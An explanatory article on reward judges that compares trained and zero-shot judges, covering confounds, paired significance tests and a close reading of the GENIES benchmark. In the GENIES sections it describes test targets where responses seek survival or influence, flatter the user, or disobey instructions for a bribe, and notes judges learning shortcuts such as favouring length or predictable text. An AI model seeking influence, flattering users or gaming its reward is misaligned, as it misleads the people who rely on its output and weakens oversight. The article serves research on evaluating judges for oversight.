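# Fair baselines when comparing trained and zero-shot reward judges

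## Reward judges, training data and distribution shift

A reward judge is a model that scores an AI system's outputs or picks the better of two, such as two summaries of the same article. Developers use reward judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because training a language model takes far more ratings than people can supply.

Here, "reward judge" covers the reward models used in reinforcement learning, the automatic metrics used in text-generation research, and prompted "LLM-as-a-judge" systems. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that all three do the same job, although fewer than 10% of the citations he counted crossed from one field to another.

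The simplest use of a reward judge is ranking answers. A language model writes, say, sixteen answers to a question, the judge scores each, and the user gets the top one. In reinforcement learning the judge has more influence, because an optimiser uses its scores to adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A mistake by the judge can then affect the whole model rather than a single answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares the judge to the environment in older reinforcement learning, such as a game that returns points, except that developers have to learn this environment from human preferences.

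Distribution shift also matters for oversight, because as AI systems improve, more of their work will be hard for people to check. Most programmers can check a function that sorts a list, but far fewer can check a long change to an operating system for a subtle security hole. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes one hope, which is to train the judge only on examples that people can label with confidence and rely on it to stay accurate elsewhere. In the paper's example, developers train a judge on requests like a grocery list for a healthy meal, then apply it to a request for sweeping advances in AI safety research.

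### Learning from preference pairs

Reward judges are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response is better. The label may come from a human annotator or, in mathematics and programming, from an answer key or a set of tests.

A scalar reward model starts as an ordinary pretrained language model, its backbone. Developers replace the output layer, which normally predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a small layer that returns a single number. That layer usually works from the model's internal state at the last token of the response. At first the number is meaningless. Training gives it meaning through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, in which the probability that response A beats response B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

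$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that A wins is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 82%. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the response the annotator chose. The loss is about 0.20 if the annotator chose A and about 1.70 if they chose B, in which case the optimiser makes a much larger correction. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to reproduce the labels. Lambert notes that developers commonly go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

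Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 82%, so a score on its own doesn't show whether a response is good. The loss also falls whenever the model scores winners above losers, whatever feature of the responses it relies on. If the longer answer won most of the training pairs, a model that rewards length would do quite well on them.

A probe is a kind of trained judge that needs much less training. The developer keeps the language model's weights fixed, records its internal activations on labelled responses, and fits a simple classifier to them. One version takes the average activation over good responses, subtracts the average over bad ones, and scores a new response by how far its activation lies along the resulting direction. The idea is that the model already represents something like quality, and that a few labels are enough to find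 that representation.

A trained generative judge writes its verdict as text. DeepSeek-GRM (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*) first writes the principles it will apply to the question, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. Its developers sampled such judgments, discarded those that disagreed with the labels, and trained the judge on the rest. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the response labelled best got the highest score and −1 otherwise. Both stages relied on labels, as the training of a scalar judge does.

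The distinction is easy to miss because generative judges are often untrained. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, rates generative judges as usually better than scalar ones on unfamiliar data. In one comparison it tabulates, a judge of each kind picked among 32 candidate answers to physics questions outside its training data. The generative judge's picks were right about 73% of the time, against 64% for the scalar judge's. But both judges had been trained, on the same backbone, so the result is evidence about the form of the verdict and doesn't show whether training was worth doing.

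### Four things called zero-shot judging

Strictly speaking, a zero-shot judge is a model used as a judge with no labelled examples of the judging task used to train it, prompt it or choose its prompt. Researchers get judgments from such models in at least four ways.

The crudest zero-shot baseline picks the response with the lower perplexity, without asking the model a question. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 have a perplexity of about 2.5, and a more predictable text has a lower one. This baseline is what Clymer and colleagues mean by "zero-shot" in their GENIES benchmark. Because perplexity measures how predictable a response is, the baseline can pick a familiar false statement over an awkwardly worded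 true one.

Alternatively, the researcher does ask a question ("Is this answer correct?") but reads the probabilities of the possible next tokens and lets the model write nothing. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the standard calculation, with $q$ for the total probability of all the tokens that express a given verdict:

$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{q(\text{YES})}{q(\text{YES}) + q(\text{NO})}$$

If the judge puts a probability of 0.30 on YES and 0.10 on NO, its score is 0.75. The approach also works outside text. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probability of the token "True" to measure whether a video shows a robot completing its task.

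In my example the other 0.60 of the probability went to tokens that were neither YES nor NO, and the formula drops it.

In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that for three small Qwen3 judges, the most likely first token was not a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a verdict on those pairs selected the response listed first about nine times in ten. Accuracy barely changed, by under one point in seven of their ten conditions, mostly because the judges were close to guessing on those pairs anyway.

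Having the model write its verdict and a program extract it avoids the problem. *SLMJury* (2026) allows ten tokens for this "quick verdict" and includes a reference answer in the prompt. This method loses the model's degree of confidence, since a YES at 51% and a YES at 99% are recorded the same way.

The last method lets the model write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, using up to 8,192 tokens in *SLMJury*. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that the probability of the final verdict token does not recover the model's confidence, because the reasoning has already settled the verdict and the token only copies it. A token probability read before any reasoning is therefore a different quantity from one read after it, even with the same model and question.

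The usual measure of a judge is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which it picks the response labelled better. Guessing gives 50%, and a tie normally earns half a point. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, score responses from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 labelled pairs. They took the judge's verdict to be either the most likely score or the average of all nine scores weighted by their probabilities, and tried both with and without having the judge reason before scoring.

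| Pairwise accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Likeliest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| After written reasoning | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Without reasoning | 72.2% | 79.3% |

Accuracy varies by almost ten points for the same untrained model. Ties account for most of the gap in the bottom row. Without reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 35% of pairs. Each tie counts as half correct, while the weighted average got 69% of those pairs right. That 19-point gain on 35% of the pairs adds between six and seven points overall. However, the same model did better with reasoning when Wang and colleagues asked it to name the better of two responses instead of scoring each, at 74.2% against 68.6% on the weighted reading.

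### Source, target and the shift between them

Developers train a judge on one set of data, the source, and test it on another, the target. When the two match, training has an obvious advantage. Gehrmann compared prompted language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an older model fine-tuned on human judgments of whether a summary is faithful to its article. The fine-tuned model's verdicts correlated with the human labels at 0.59, and none of the prompted models got above 0.50. He had tuned the prompt on labelled validation data, which should have helped the prompted models but also means they were not strictly zero-shot. He allows that quirks in the annotations may explain some of the gap.

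Distribution shift is a difference between the source data a judge is trained on and the target data it is tested on. For example, a judge might be trained on easy coding problems, such as reversing a string or counting the vowels in a sentence. In the training pairs, the wrong program often crashes or ignores part of the request, and the judge's scores come to track those signs. The judge might then be tested on hard problems, where both programs run and look professional, but one fails when two users save a file at the same moment. If the judge learned to trace what a program does, some of that skill should carry over, but learning to spot sloppy code would not help because neither program looks sloppy.

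Data can shift in ways other than difficulty. The survey by Liu and colleagues distinguishes changes in the questions, the style of the responses and the subject. It reports an experiment in which Levine and colleagues swapped certain words in the responses for random ones, which lowered a judge's accuracy from 72.3% to about 65.7%. Translating the prompts lowered it from 72.3% to about 70.3%.

The evidence on whether training on easy problems helps with harder ones is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted benchmark questions into ten difficulty levels and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on one level at a time. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, training on the easiest level helped with neighbouring levels, but performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the scale. That experiment tested solving problems, and judging solutions may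 transfer differently. The same survey describes work by Sun and colleagues that trained judges on easier mathematics problems and used them to weight the votes among candidate answers to harder ones. This improved results by 8 to 10% over a plain majority vote.

Oversight depends on this transfer because people cannot label work on the target if they cannot reliably tell good from bad. Without labels, they can neither train a judge there nor measure how well one performs. Researchers can instead choose a hard target with known answers, hide those answers during training, and then test how well the judge performs. The hard coding problems serve as this kind of target, standing in for work that nobody can check.

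A trained judge's accuracy can fall from source to target because the target problems are harder for every judge, so the fall alone doesn't show how well its training transfers. A zero-shot judge is the natural baseline because it shows what a model can do on the target without the source labels. The zero-shot advantage is the zero-shot judge's pairwise accuracy on the target minus that of a judge trained only on source data. If the zero-shot judge gets 74% of the hard pairs right and the trained judge gets 68%, the advantage is six percentage points.

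When a zero-shot judge beats a trained one on unfamiliar data, the training may have failed to transfer, or the comparison may have been uneven. If the trained judge's own backbone would have scored only 60% when prompted without any training, then training added eight points on problems unlike any in the source data, and the zero-shot judge won because it was a different and stronger model. The method of reading a judge's score can also change which judge wins. Against a trained judge at 75%, the Llama model above would trail by 5.4 points when read by its likeliest score after reasoning, but lead by 4.3 when read by its weighted average without reasoning. The gap can also depend on the prompt, the use of target labels to select a judge, the computing power on each side and earlier exposure to the test items.

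## What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Whether a comparison between a trained and a zero-shot judge is fair depends on what the researcher wants to learn from it. Three questions are easy to run together:

- What does training on the source data do to a given backbone? The researcher needs the same model on both sides, prompted on one and trained on the other.
- Which available judge should a developer use? Any model may enter, as long as the judges cost about the same to run.
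- How much does a model already know that either prompting or training could draw out? Both methods may use target labels here, in equal numbers, because the aim is to measure the model's knowledge and not transfer from the source.

### One set of scores with three winners

Suppose a team has labelled source data and two models. The team can fine-tune Model A. Model B is newer and costs the same per verdict, but its owner doesn't allow fine-tuning. All the scores below are invented.

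| Judge | Target labels used | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, prompted | None | 62% |
| Model A, fine-tuned on the source | None | 68% |
| Model B, prompted | None | 74% |
| Model A, probe fitted to target labels | 200 | 75% |
| Model A, prompt chosen with target labels | 200 | 78% |

Training on the source data helped Model A, raising its score from 62% to 68%. A developer with no target labels can choose only among the first three rows, and should use Model B without training. As a measure of what Model A already encodes, the carefully chosen prompt beats the probe, 78% to 75%. With the same weights, Model A had both the lowest and the highest score in the table, depending on the prompt.

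The zero-shot advantage here is minus six points if the zero-shot judge is Model A and plus six if it is Model B.

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024), a critique of AI agent benchmarks, similarly separates the scientific question from the purchasing one. It advises controlling for computing power when asking what made a model better, and using dollar prices when choosing a product. Substitutes for price can mislead a buyer. In June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although a chart from Mixtral's developer, based on the number of parameters active at once, showed their costs as about equal. If judges can't be matched on price, a developer can instead plot accuracy against cost and discard any judge that another beats on both. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) does this for agents.

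Giving both methods target labels resembles a remedy called train-before-test, which *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes. Researchers train every model on the task before testing it, so that no model leads merely because its earlier training included the task, but the result then depends on the training set. The training data for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, focus on reading comprehension, so they prepare models poorly for the test. Judges raise a further problem because a probe fitted to thousands of target labels may learn the task from those labels, and its accuracy would then overstate what the model had learned beforehand.

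### What the inference assumes

"The zero-shot judge wins on the target, so training does not transfer" is a claim about what the source data did to a backbone. It needs five premises:

1. The zero-shot judge had no target labels by any route.
2. The trained judge was the best that the source data allow.
3. Only training differs between the two judges.
4. The test items are new to both judges.
5. The gap exceeds sampling error.

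Target labels most obviously reach a zero-shot judge when a researcher tries several prompts and reports the one that scored best. They can also enter earlier, during the model's training. *Task Contamination* (2023) looked for examples of RTE, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, in the data used to turn the language model LLaMA into two chat models, Alpaca and Vicuna. It found 33 in Vicuna's data and none in Alpaca's. Vicuna improved on LLaMA by 10.6% at the task and Alpaca by 3.1%. The two chat models also differ in other ways, so this is suggestive at best, but it shows how a "zero-shot" score can rest on unreported labelled examples.

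Using the same backbone on both sides doesn't fully solve this problem, because fine-tuning can overwrite what the backbone learned earlier. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this for image recognition in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, trained it further on pictures in some visual styles, and tested it on another style. On a set of 65 kinds of object, the network scored 67.9% when they updated only the last layer and 65.5% when they fine-tuned the whole network. With a network pretrained on images without labels, full fine-tuning scored higher, at 57.3% compared with 43.4%.

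Yu and colleagues conclude from the first result that ImageNet's labels had leaked part of the answer, and that the lightly trained network kept more of it. The result could also be read as showing that extra training on the source data hurts generalisation. The switch in pretraining doesn't settle this on its own, because it also made the network weaker overall. But on another dataset, the two methods scored about the same on photographs (97.7% and 97.4%), which resemble ImageNet. On sketches, which don't resemble it, updating only the last layer scored 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for the other method. Leaked labels would produce this pattern, and I find the evidence fairly convincing.

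A researcher who trains once with default settings, or stops training at a bad moment, cannot assume that the trained judge is the best the source data allow. The confound is selection, because the researcher must choose settings and checkpoints without target labels. Using target labels to choose is called oracle selection, and it added between 0.07 and 1.26 points in Yu and colleagues' image tests. The training method matters too. If a fine-tuned judge loses to a prompted one, but a probe fitted to the same source labels beats the prompted one, the source data contained something that transfers.

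To measure the effect of training, a comparison must hold everything else fixed. Compute is usually what differs, because one judge is a larger model or writes thousands of tokens before its verdict. With a scalar reward model, the form of the verdict differs too. Its scores mean nothing before training, so the researcher has to compare it with a prompted model that gives its verdict in another form. A generative judge allows a closer match if it uses the same prompt, token limit and method of reading the verdict before and after training.

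A fair comparison assumes that the test items are new to both judges, and contamination violates that assumption. If the judges share a backbone, any test items in its pretraining text are common to both, though training may change how well each judge retains them. If the backbones differ, the items may have been in one judge's pretraining text but not the other's.

Each of these confounds can favour either judge:

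| Confound | Favours the zero-shot judge when | Favours the trained judge when |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt choice | the researcher picks its prompt by accuracy on the target | the researcher tries a single poor prompt, or an answer format that loses verdicts |
| Selection without target labels | the researcher trains once on default settings or keeps a bad checkpoint | the researcher picks the checkpoint by accuracy on the target |
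| Unequal compute | it is a larger model or reasons at length | it has the larger backbone or takes a vote over many samples |
| Contamination | its pretraining text included the test items | the source data include close copies of the test items |

Finding a flaw in a published comparison doesn't show that the true zero-shot advantage is smaller than reported. For example, a researcher might use the same target labels to choose both the zero-shot prompt and the trained checkpoint. The two errors could roughly cancel or leave either judge ahead.

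### Sampling error on shared test pairs

The remaining premise, that the gap exceeds sampling error, is the easiest to check. Yet *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, notes that the literature has largely reported scores without error bars. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the standard treatment, models the test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. A different draw would have given different scores, and the standard error measures how much scores typically vary between draws.

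Both judges see the same items, so the test must be paired. An unusually hard draw pulls both scores down together, and a paired test removes that shared movement by working with the difference between the judges on each item. Suppose 500 response pairs give these invented results:

| | Trained judge right | Trained judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge right | 312 | 58 |
| Zero-shot judge wrong | 43 | 87 |

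Of the 500 pairs, the zero-shot judge is right on 370 (74%) and the trained judge on 355 (71%), a lead of three points. The lead comes entirely from the 101 pairs (about 20%) on which only one judge is right. The zero-shot judge is right on 58 of these and the trained judge on 43.

To get the standard error, score each pair +1 if only the zero-shot judge is right, −1 if only the trained judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the lead. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. With $b$ and $c$ for the two kinds of split pair and $n$ for the total, the standard error of the lead is

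$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

The standard error here is $\sqrt{(0.202 - 0.0009)/500}$, or 2.0 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±3.9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 0.9-point lead for the trained judge to a 6.9-point lead for the zero-shot judge. If ties earn half a point, some differences will be ±0.5, and the researcher calculates the variance of the differences in the same way.

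The difference is also not significant under McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) calls the standard test for this purpose. The test statistic, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, is 225/101, or 2.2, below the conventional 5% threshold of 3.84. With 101 split pairs, the zero-shot judge would need to win them by 61 to 40, a lead of 4.2 points, to exceed that threshold.

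An unpaired calculation from the two accuracies alone would give an interval of plus or minus 5.5 points. Pairing narrows the interval more when the judges disagree less often. If the same three-point lead came from only 25 disagreements, 20 to 5, the interval would shrink to plus or minus 1.9 points and the lead would be clear. If the judges' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 40% of pairs and pairing would not narrow the interval. Readers can't work out the number of disagreements from two published accuracies, so papers should release each judge's verdict on every item.

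Small test sets also exaggerate the leads that reach statistical significance. In a worked example by Card and colleagues, one model is truly two points better than another, they agree on 90% of items, and the test has 500 items. The experiment would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. When it did, the average measured lead would be nearly four points, because only samples that overstate the lead reach significance. Miller calculates that 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, but he assumes scores that vary less than right-or-wrong verdicts do. For judges that disagree on 20% of pairs, his formula gives about 1,740.

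These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but preference benchmarks often build many pairs from one prompt. To test judges' consistency, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, generated six answers to each of 650 questions, which makes 9,750 pairs. A judge that misunderstands one question may get many of its 15 pairs wrong together. A clustered standard error accounts for this by treating related items as partly repeating one another. Miller found that it was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times the naive standard error on three real benchmarks. At 1.9 times, the interval in the invented example would be plus or minus 7.5 points.

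Testing many judges, prompts or targets makes false positives more likely, because about one comparison in twenty will pass the 5% threshold when no difference exists. Six judges make 15 possible pairwise comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

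Papers that find trained judges "no better" than a prompt need an equivalence test, because a gap that isn't statistically significant may only mean the test set was small. An equivalence test sets in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible, then checks whether the confidence interval for the difference in scores (by convention a 90% interval) lies entirely within that margin. With a margin of two points and judges that disagree on 20% of pairs, establishing equivalence would take about 1,350 pairs even if the two scores were identical, so 500 pairs would not be enough.

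### Training seeds and repeated calls

All of this treats the trained judge as fixed, but its score will change if it is retrained with a different random seed, which alters the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one fine-tuning recipe with new seeds and found variation roughly twice the usual sampling error. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports accuracies over five seeds on standard language tasks. On three of the less stable tasks, the variances correspond to standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 points.

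Stability on the source doesn't guarantee stability on the target. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five fine-tuning seeds on each of five backbones that differed only in their pretraining seed. On held-out source data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 points. Yet when two of these models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 new answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on both summarisation and dialogue. Several of the 16 answers may be good, so this disagreement doesn't show how much accuracy would vary on the target, and researchers have to measure that on the target itself.

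There is some dispute about whether variation across training seeds belongs in the error bar. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that this variation is an intuitive yardstick but not the statistical one. Reruns on the same questions don't capture the chance variation in which questions are in the test, and a seed on which training collapses can produce a highly significant gap. I think the answer depends on which of the three questions is being asked. A developer choosing between two finished judges will deploy one particular set of weights, so how other seeds would have turned out is irrelevant. But "training does not transfer" is a claim about a training recipe, and a single run is only one sample of what that recipe produces.

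In the invented example, suppose the trained judge's target accuracy varies across seeds with a standard deviation of two points. The variance from seeds adds to the variance from sampling pairs, so the standard error for a single run is $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 2.0^2}$, or 2.8 points, and the interval widens from 3.9 to about 5.5 points either way. Averaging five runs narrows it to about 4.3. More seeds can't bring it below about 3.9 unless the judges also disagree less often, because every run is scored on the same 500 pairs.

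A zero-shot judge that samples its answers also varies from one call to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that task. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because he chose closely matched responses. He also shuffled their order between calls, so some of the disagreement may reflect a preference for whichever response came first.

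Unlike variation across training seeds, this noise is already included in the plus or minus 3.9 points if the judge made one independent call per pair, because random verdicts help create the split pairs. Adding it again would count it twice. Researchers can reduce it by calling the judge several times on each pair and averaging how often it is right. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two calls cut the variance of a model's score by a third and four cut it by half. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) for this purpose, since that changes the model's behaviour and can make scores differ more from question to question.

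A majority vote over several calls creates a new judge with its own accuracy, whereas averaging over calls gives a more precise estimate of a single call's accuracy. Yagubyan needed 11 calls on average for the vote to match the 50-call majority 95% of the time, and a judge that votes over 11 calls costs about 11 times as much to run as one that uses a single call.

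## The GENIES tests, where trained judges sometimes lose to a zero-shot rule

In 2023 Clymer and colleagues tested how well reward judges trained on one kind of instruction work on another, across 69 distribution shifts. A zero-shot baseline sometimes beat the trained judges. Their main results are for LLaMA-30B, a language model that Meta released in early 2023 without chat training. In each test the judge gets an instruction and two responses, one of which usually breaks the instruction outright, and has to pick the better response.

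The paper calls many of the shifts "extreme", meaning only that the source and target differ greatly. A judge might be trained on Python problems and tested on US history questions, or trained in English and tested in Spanish. Judges often did well on these shifts. After training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to 84% of the history questions.

The "probing" shifts test for particular mistakes. In ordinary data, the response that follows the instruction also tends to be helpful, accurate and similar to text on the internet, so a judge can score well by tracking any of these qualities. In the probing targets, they no longer go together. The prompts in wrong_arc ask for incorrect answers to science questions, and those in reward_seeking offer the responder $100 or a free personal trainer for disobeying. In a third test, the better response is always the shorter one in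 the source and the longer one in the target.

Clymer and colleagues then kept 15 of the 69 shifts as the GENIES benchmark, aiming for a varied set on which standard fine-tuning did badly. They classify nine of the 15 as extreme and six as probing.

### Seven tuning methods

All seven methods start from the same backbone, and none may use target labels. They differ in how much of the model they change.

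- LoRA, the standard fine-tuning method here, adds small trainable matrices to the model and leaves the original weights alone. The result is a scalar reward model.
- Prompt-tuning leaves the weights alone too, and learns a short run of input vectors that go in front of the text.
- Mass Mean Shift is a difference-of-averages probe. It reads 48 attention heads (components that move information between tokens), chosen because they best predict the source labels.
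- LAT (Linear Artificial Tomography) also subtracts averages, but it reads the 16 most predictive layers. Clymer and colleagues tried it with two prompts, one of which asks the model to consider how far the responder followed the instruction.
- CCS (Contrast Consistent Search) shows the model each response twice, followed by a question about whether it obeys the instruction and then "Yes" or "No". It looks for a direction along which the two versions get probabilities that add up to one. It uses no labels, so it isn't a trained judge in the strict sense.
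- CRA (Contrastive Representation Arithmetic) uses the same Yes and No versions but adds labels. It subtracts the Yes-minus-No difference for the bad response from that for the good one. The effect of the word "Yes" should cancel out, leaving something closer to truth.
- Few-shot prompting puts five source examples in front of the target item and then applies the same rule as the zero-shot baseline.

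### Differential elicitation

The benchmark's main metric is differential elicitation:

$$DE = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

$S$ is the accuracy that a judge tuned on the source gets on the target. $Z$ is the zero-shot baseline's accuracy on the same target. $T$, which the paper calls target-tuned capability, is the model's accuracy after training on up to 650 labeled target examples with whichever of the seven methods does best. LoRA was the best method for 81% of targets.

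Dividing by $T$ is meant to separate poor transfer from lack of ability. A model that saw little Spanish in pretraining may judge Spanish answers badly whatever the source data, and $T$ will then be low as well. For the history result, the paper reports that the judge trained on Python reached 87% of its target-tuned capability, so $T$ was about 0.84/0.87, or 97%. If the zero-shot baseline had scored 74% (an invented figure), differential elicitation would be (0.84 − 0.74)/0.97, or about 10%.

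$T$ is only a rough ceiling. Some of the targets are simple logic puzzles, such as ranking seven materials by density from a list of clues, and even the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA solved 99% of these after fine-tuning. Clymer and colleagues suspect that the training taught the model to solve the puzzles, in which case $T$ overstates what the model knew beforehand. Some target sets also contain cues that reveal the right answer. In the sycophancy data, the right answer always goes with certain prompts, so the researchers measured $T$ on a cleaned version.

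None of this can change which judge does better, because the sign of the metric depends only on $S - Z$. $T$ was close to one for most targets, so differential elicitation is roughly the zero-shot advantage with the sign reversed. A score of 12% means the zero-shot baseline trails by about 12 points.

### The average results

| Method | 15 benchmark shifts | Extreme shifts | Probing shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
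| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 7% | 14% |
| LAT, first prompt | 9% | 1% | 13% |
| CRA | 9% | 3% | 10% |
| LAT, second prompt | 4% | −3% | 11% |
| CCS | 4% | −20% | 16% |
| LoRA | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Few-shot | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Zero-shot | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random guessing | −1% | −24% | 8% |
| Prompt-tuning | −1% | −6% | 9% |

On average, most of the trained methods beat the zero-shot baseline on GENIES, and only prompt-tuning fell behind, by one point. Anyone who cites GENIES as a case where training lost is relying on results from individual shifts.

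Random guessing scored within one point of the zero-shot baseline, so the baseline must have averaged about 51% on these 15 targets. LoRA's 4-point gain over this weak baseline put it only about five points above chance. CCS gained the same 4 points, although it had learned almost nothing. It was right only 53% of the time even when researchers fitted it on the target itself.

The zero-shot baseline averages near chance, but it performs very differently on the two groups of shifts. On the extreme shifts, the coin flip trails it by 24%, which puts the baseline at roughly 73%. On the probing shifts, the coin flip leads by 8%, which puts the baseline at about 42%. The baseline judges ordinary responses fairly well but does worse than chance on many of the items designed to mislead.

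The benchmark also ranks methods by calibration, or how well a judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Random guessing ranks first by a wide margin, with an error of 0.01 against 0.30 for Mass Mean Shift, because its confidence is always 50% and it is right half the time. Calibration scores therefore mean little without accuracy scores.

### Individual shifts

Clymer and colleagues also report results for each shift for five of the methods, leaving out prompt-tuning, few-shot prompting and the second LAT prompt. On two shifts, none of the five beats the zero-shot baseline. Each scores below the baseline or ties with it when the judge is trained on easy programming problems and tested on hard ones. All five score below it when the judge is trained on alpaca_mmlu, a mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions, and tested on pattern puzzles based on Raven's Matrices, an intelligence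 test.

The programming result is the most relevant to oversight. The puzzle result is weaker evidence about whether training transfers in general, because the source data contains nothing like the puzzles. When LLaMA-30B trained on easy Raven puzzles instead, it reached 75% on the hard ones.

On five of the six probing shifts in the benchmark, all with alpaca_mmlu as the source, the results look like this:

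| Target | Random | LoRA | Mass Mean Shift | LAT | CCS | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong_arc (asks for wrong answers) | 36% | −9% | −8% | −6% | 38% | −5% |
| truthful_qa (common misconceptions) | 11% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 25% | 9% |
| sycophancy_mimicry (going along with the user) | 0% | −10% | 23% | 41% | 11% | −23% |
| survival_influence (wanting survival or influence) | 16% | 30% | 20% | 3% | 21% | 2% |
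| reward_seeking (bribes to disobey) | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

No method wins on every test. On sycophancy, LAT is 41 points ahead of the baseline and CRA is 23 points behind it, though both are probes on the same model with the same source labels. Some of the wins also mean little. On truthful_qa, LAT and CRA beat the zero-shot baseline by 10% and 9% but still do worse than a coin flip, which beats it by 11%. On reward_seeking, every method, including the baseline, scores within a few points of chance.

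### A baseline with no question in it

The "zero-shot" judge in GENIES is the perplexity rule, which picks the response whose tokens have the higher average log-probability. It doesn't prompt the model to say which response is better. A judge that does, even one built on the same weights, could score higher or lower, so GENIES doesn't show whether training beats prompting. The few-shot baseline doesn't show this either, because it applies the same likelihood rule with examples added to the context. Across shifts, its accuracy correlates with the zero-shot accuracy at 0.94.

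The rule's weakness is clearest on wrong_arc. Suppose the instruction is to give a wrong answer when asked which gas plants absorb, and the two responses are "carbon dioxide" and "helium". A model trained on internet text will assign "carbon dioxide" a higher probability, so the rule picks it, even though it is labeled as the worse response.

The random row shows how badly this goes. A coin flip has an accuracy of 0.5 and a differential elicitation of 0.36 on this target, so

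$$\frac{0.5 - Z}{T} = 0.36, \qquad Z = 0.5 - 0.36\,T$$

With $T$ at 0.95, the zero-shot accuracy comes out at about 16%. $T$ can't exceed 1, so $Z$ can't be below 14%. The paper also lists the zero-shot accuracy directly, at 18.4%, which implies a $T$ of about 0.88. With both numbers in hand, the other scores in the row convert back into plain accuracies:

| Judge on wrong_arc | Approximate accuracy |
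|---|---|
| CCS | 52% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Zero-shot rule | 18% |
| CRA | 14% |
| LAT | 13% |
| Mass Mean Shift | 11% |
| LoRA | 10% |

The zero-shot rule beats all four methods that use labels, and its advantage over LoRA is about eight points by the usual definition. But nobody would use either judge here, and the rule scores higher because it makes the same mistake as LoRA slightly less often.

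LoRA's training did affect the judge's verdicts on this target, since 10% accuracy is far below chance. The judge learned from the source that accurate answers win, and it still picks the accurate answer on nine target items in ten, although the correct choice there is the inaccurate one. Reversing its verdicts would give 90% accuracy, but a developer would need some target labels to know that they should be reversed.

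### Shared mistakes

Trained judges and the zero-shot likelihood rule tend to fail on the same targets. Across the 69 shifts, Clymer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between LoRA's accuracy and the rule's. The two also agreed on 70% of individual examples. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on between 47% and 57%, based on the rule's accuracy on the two groups of shifts. LoRA matched the real labels on only 66% of examples, so it agreed with the rule more often than with the right answers.

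This is odd, because the trained judge doesn't use likelihoods. Its output layer starts out random, and swapping the labels would make it prefer the worse responses. Training may teach the judge to favour predictable text, since the likelihood rule is right on 78% of source pairs for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing ones. If so, the judges should resemble the rule most closely after training on sources where the rule works best. The researchers found only a weak relationship, with a correlation of 0.2.

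The GENIES paper suggests instead that training favours features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, and that these happen to go with low perplexity, though it calls its evidence for this weak. A further experiment does show that the choice of training data matters. When judges were trained on datasets where the likelihood rule is mostly wrong, the link between the rule's accuracy and the trained judges' accuracy disappeared. If the judges had been learning to use perplexity itself, the link should have turned negative.

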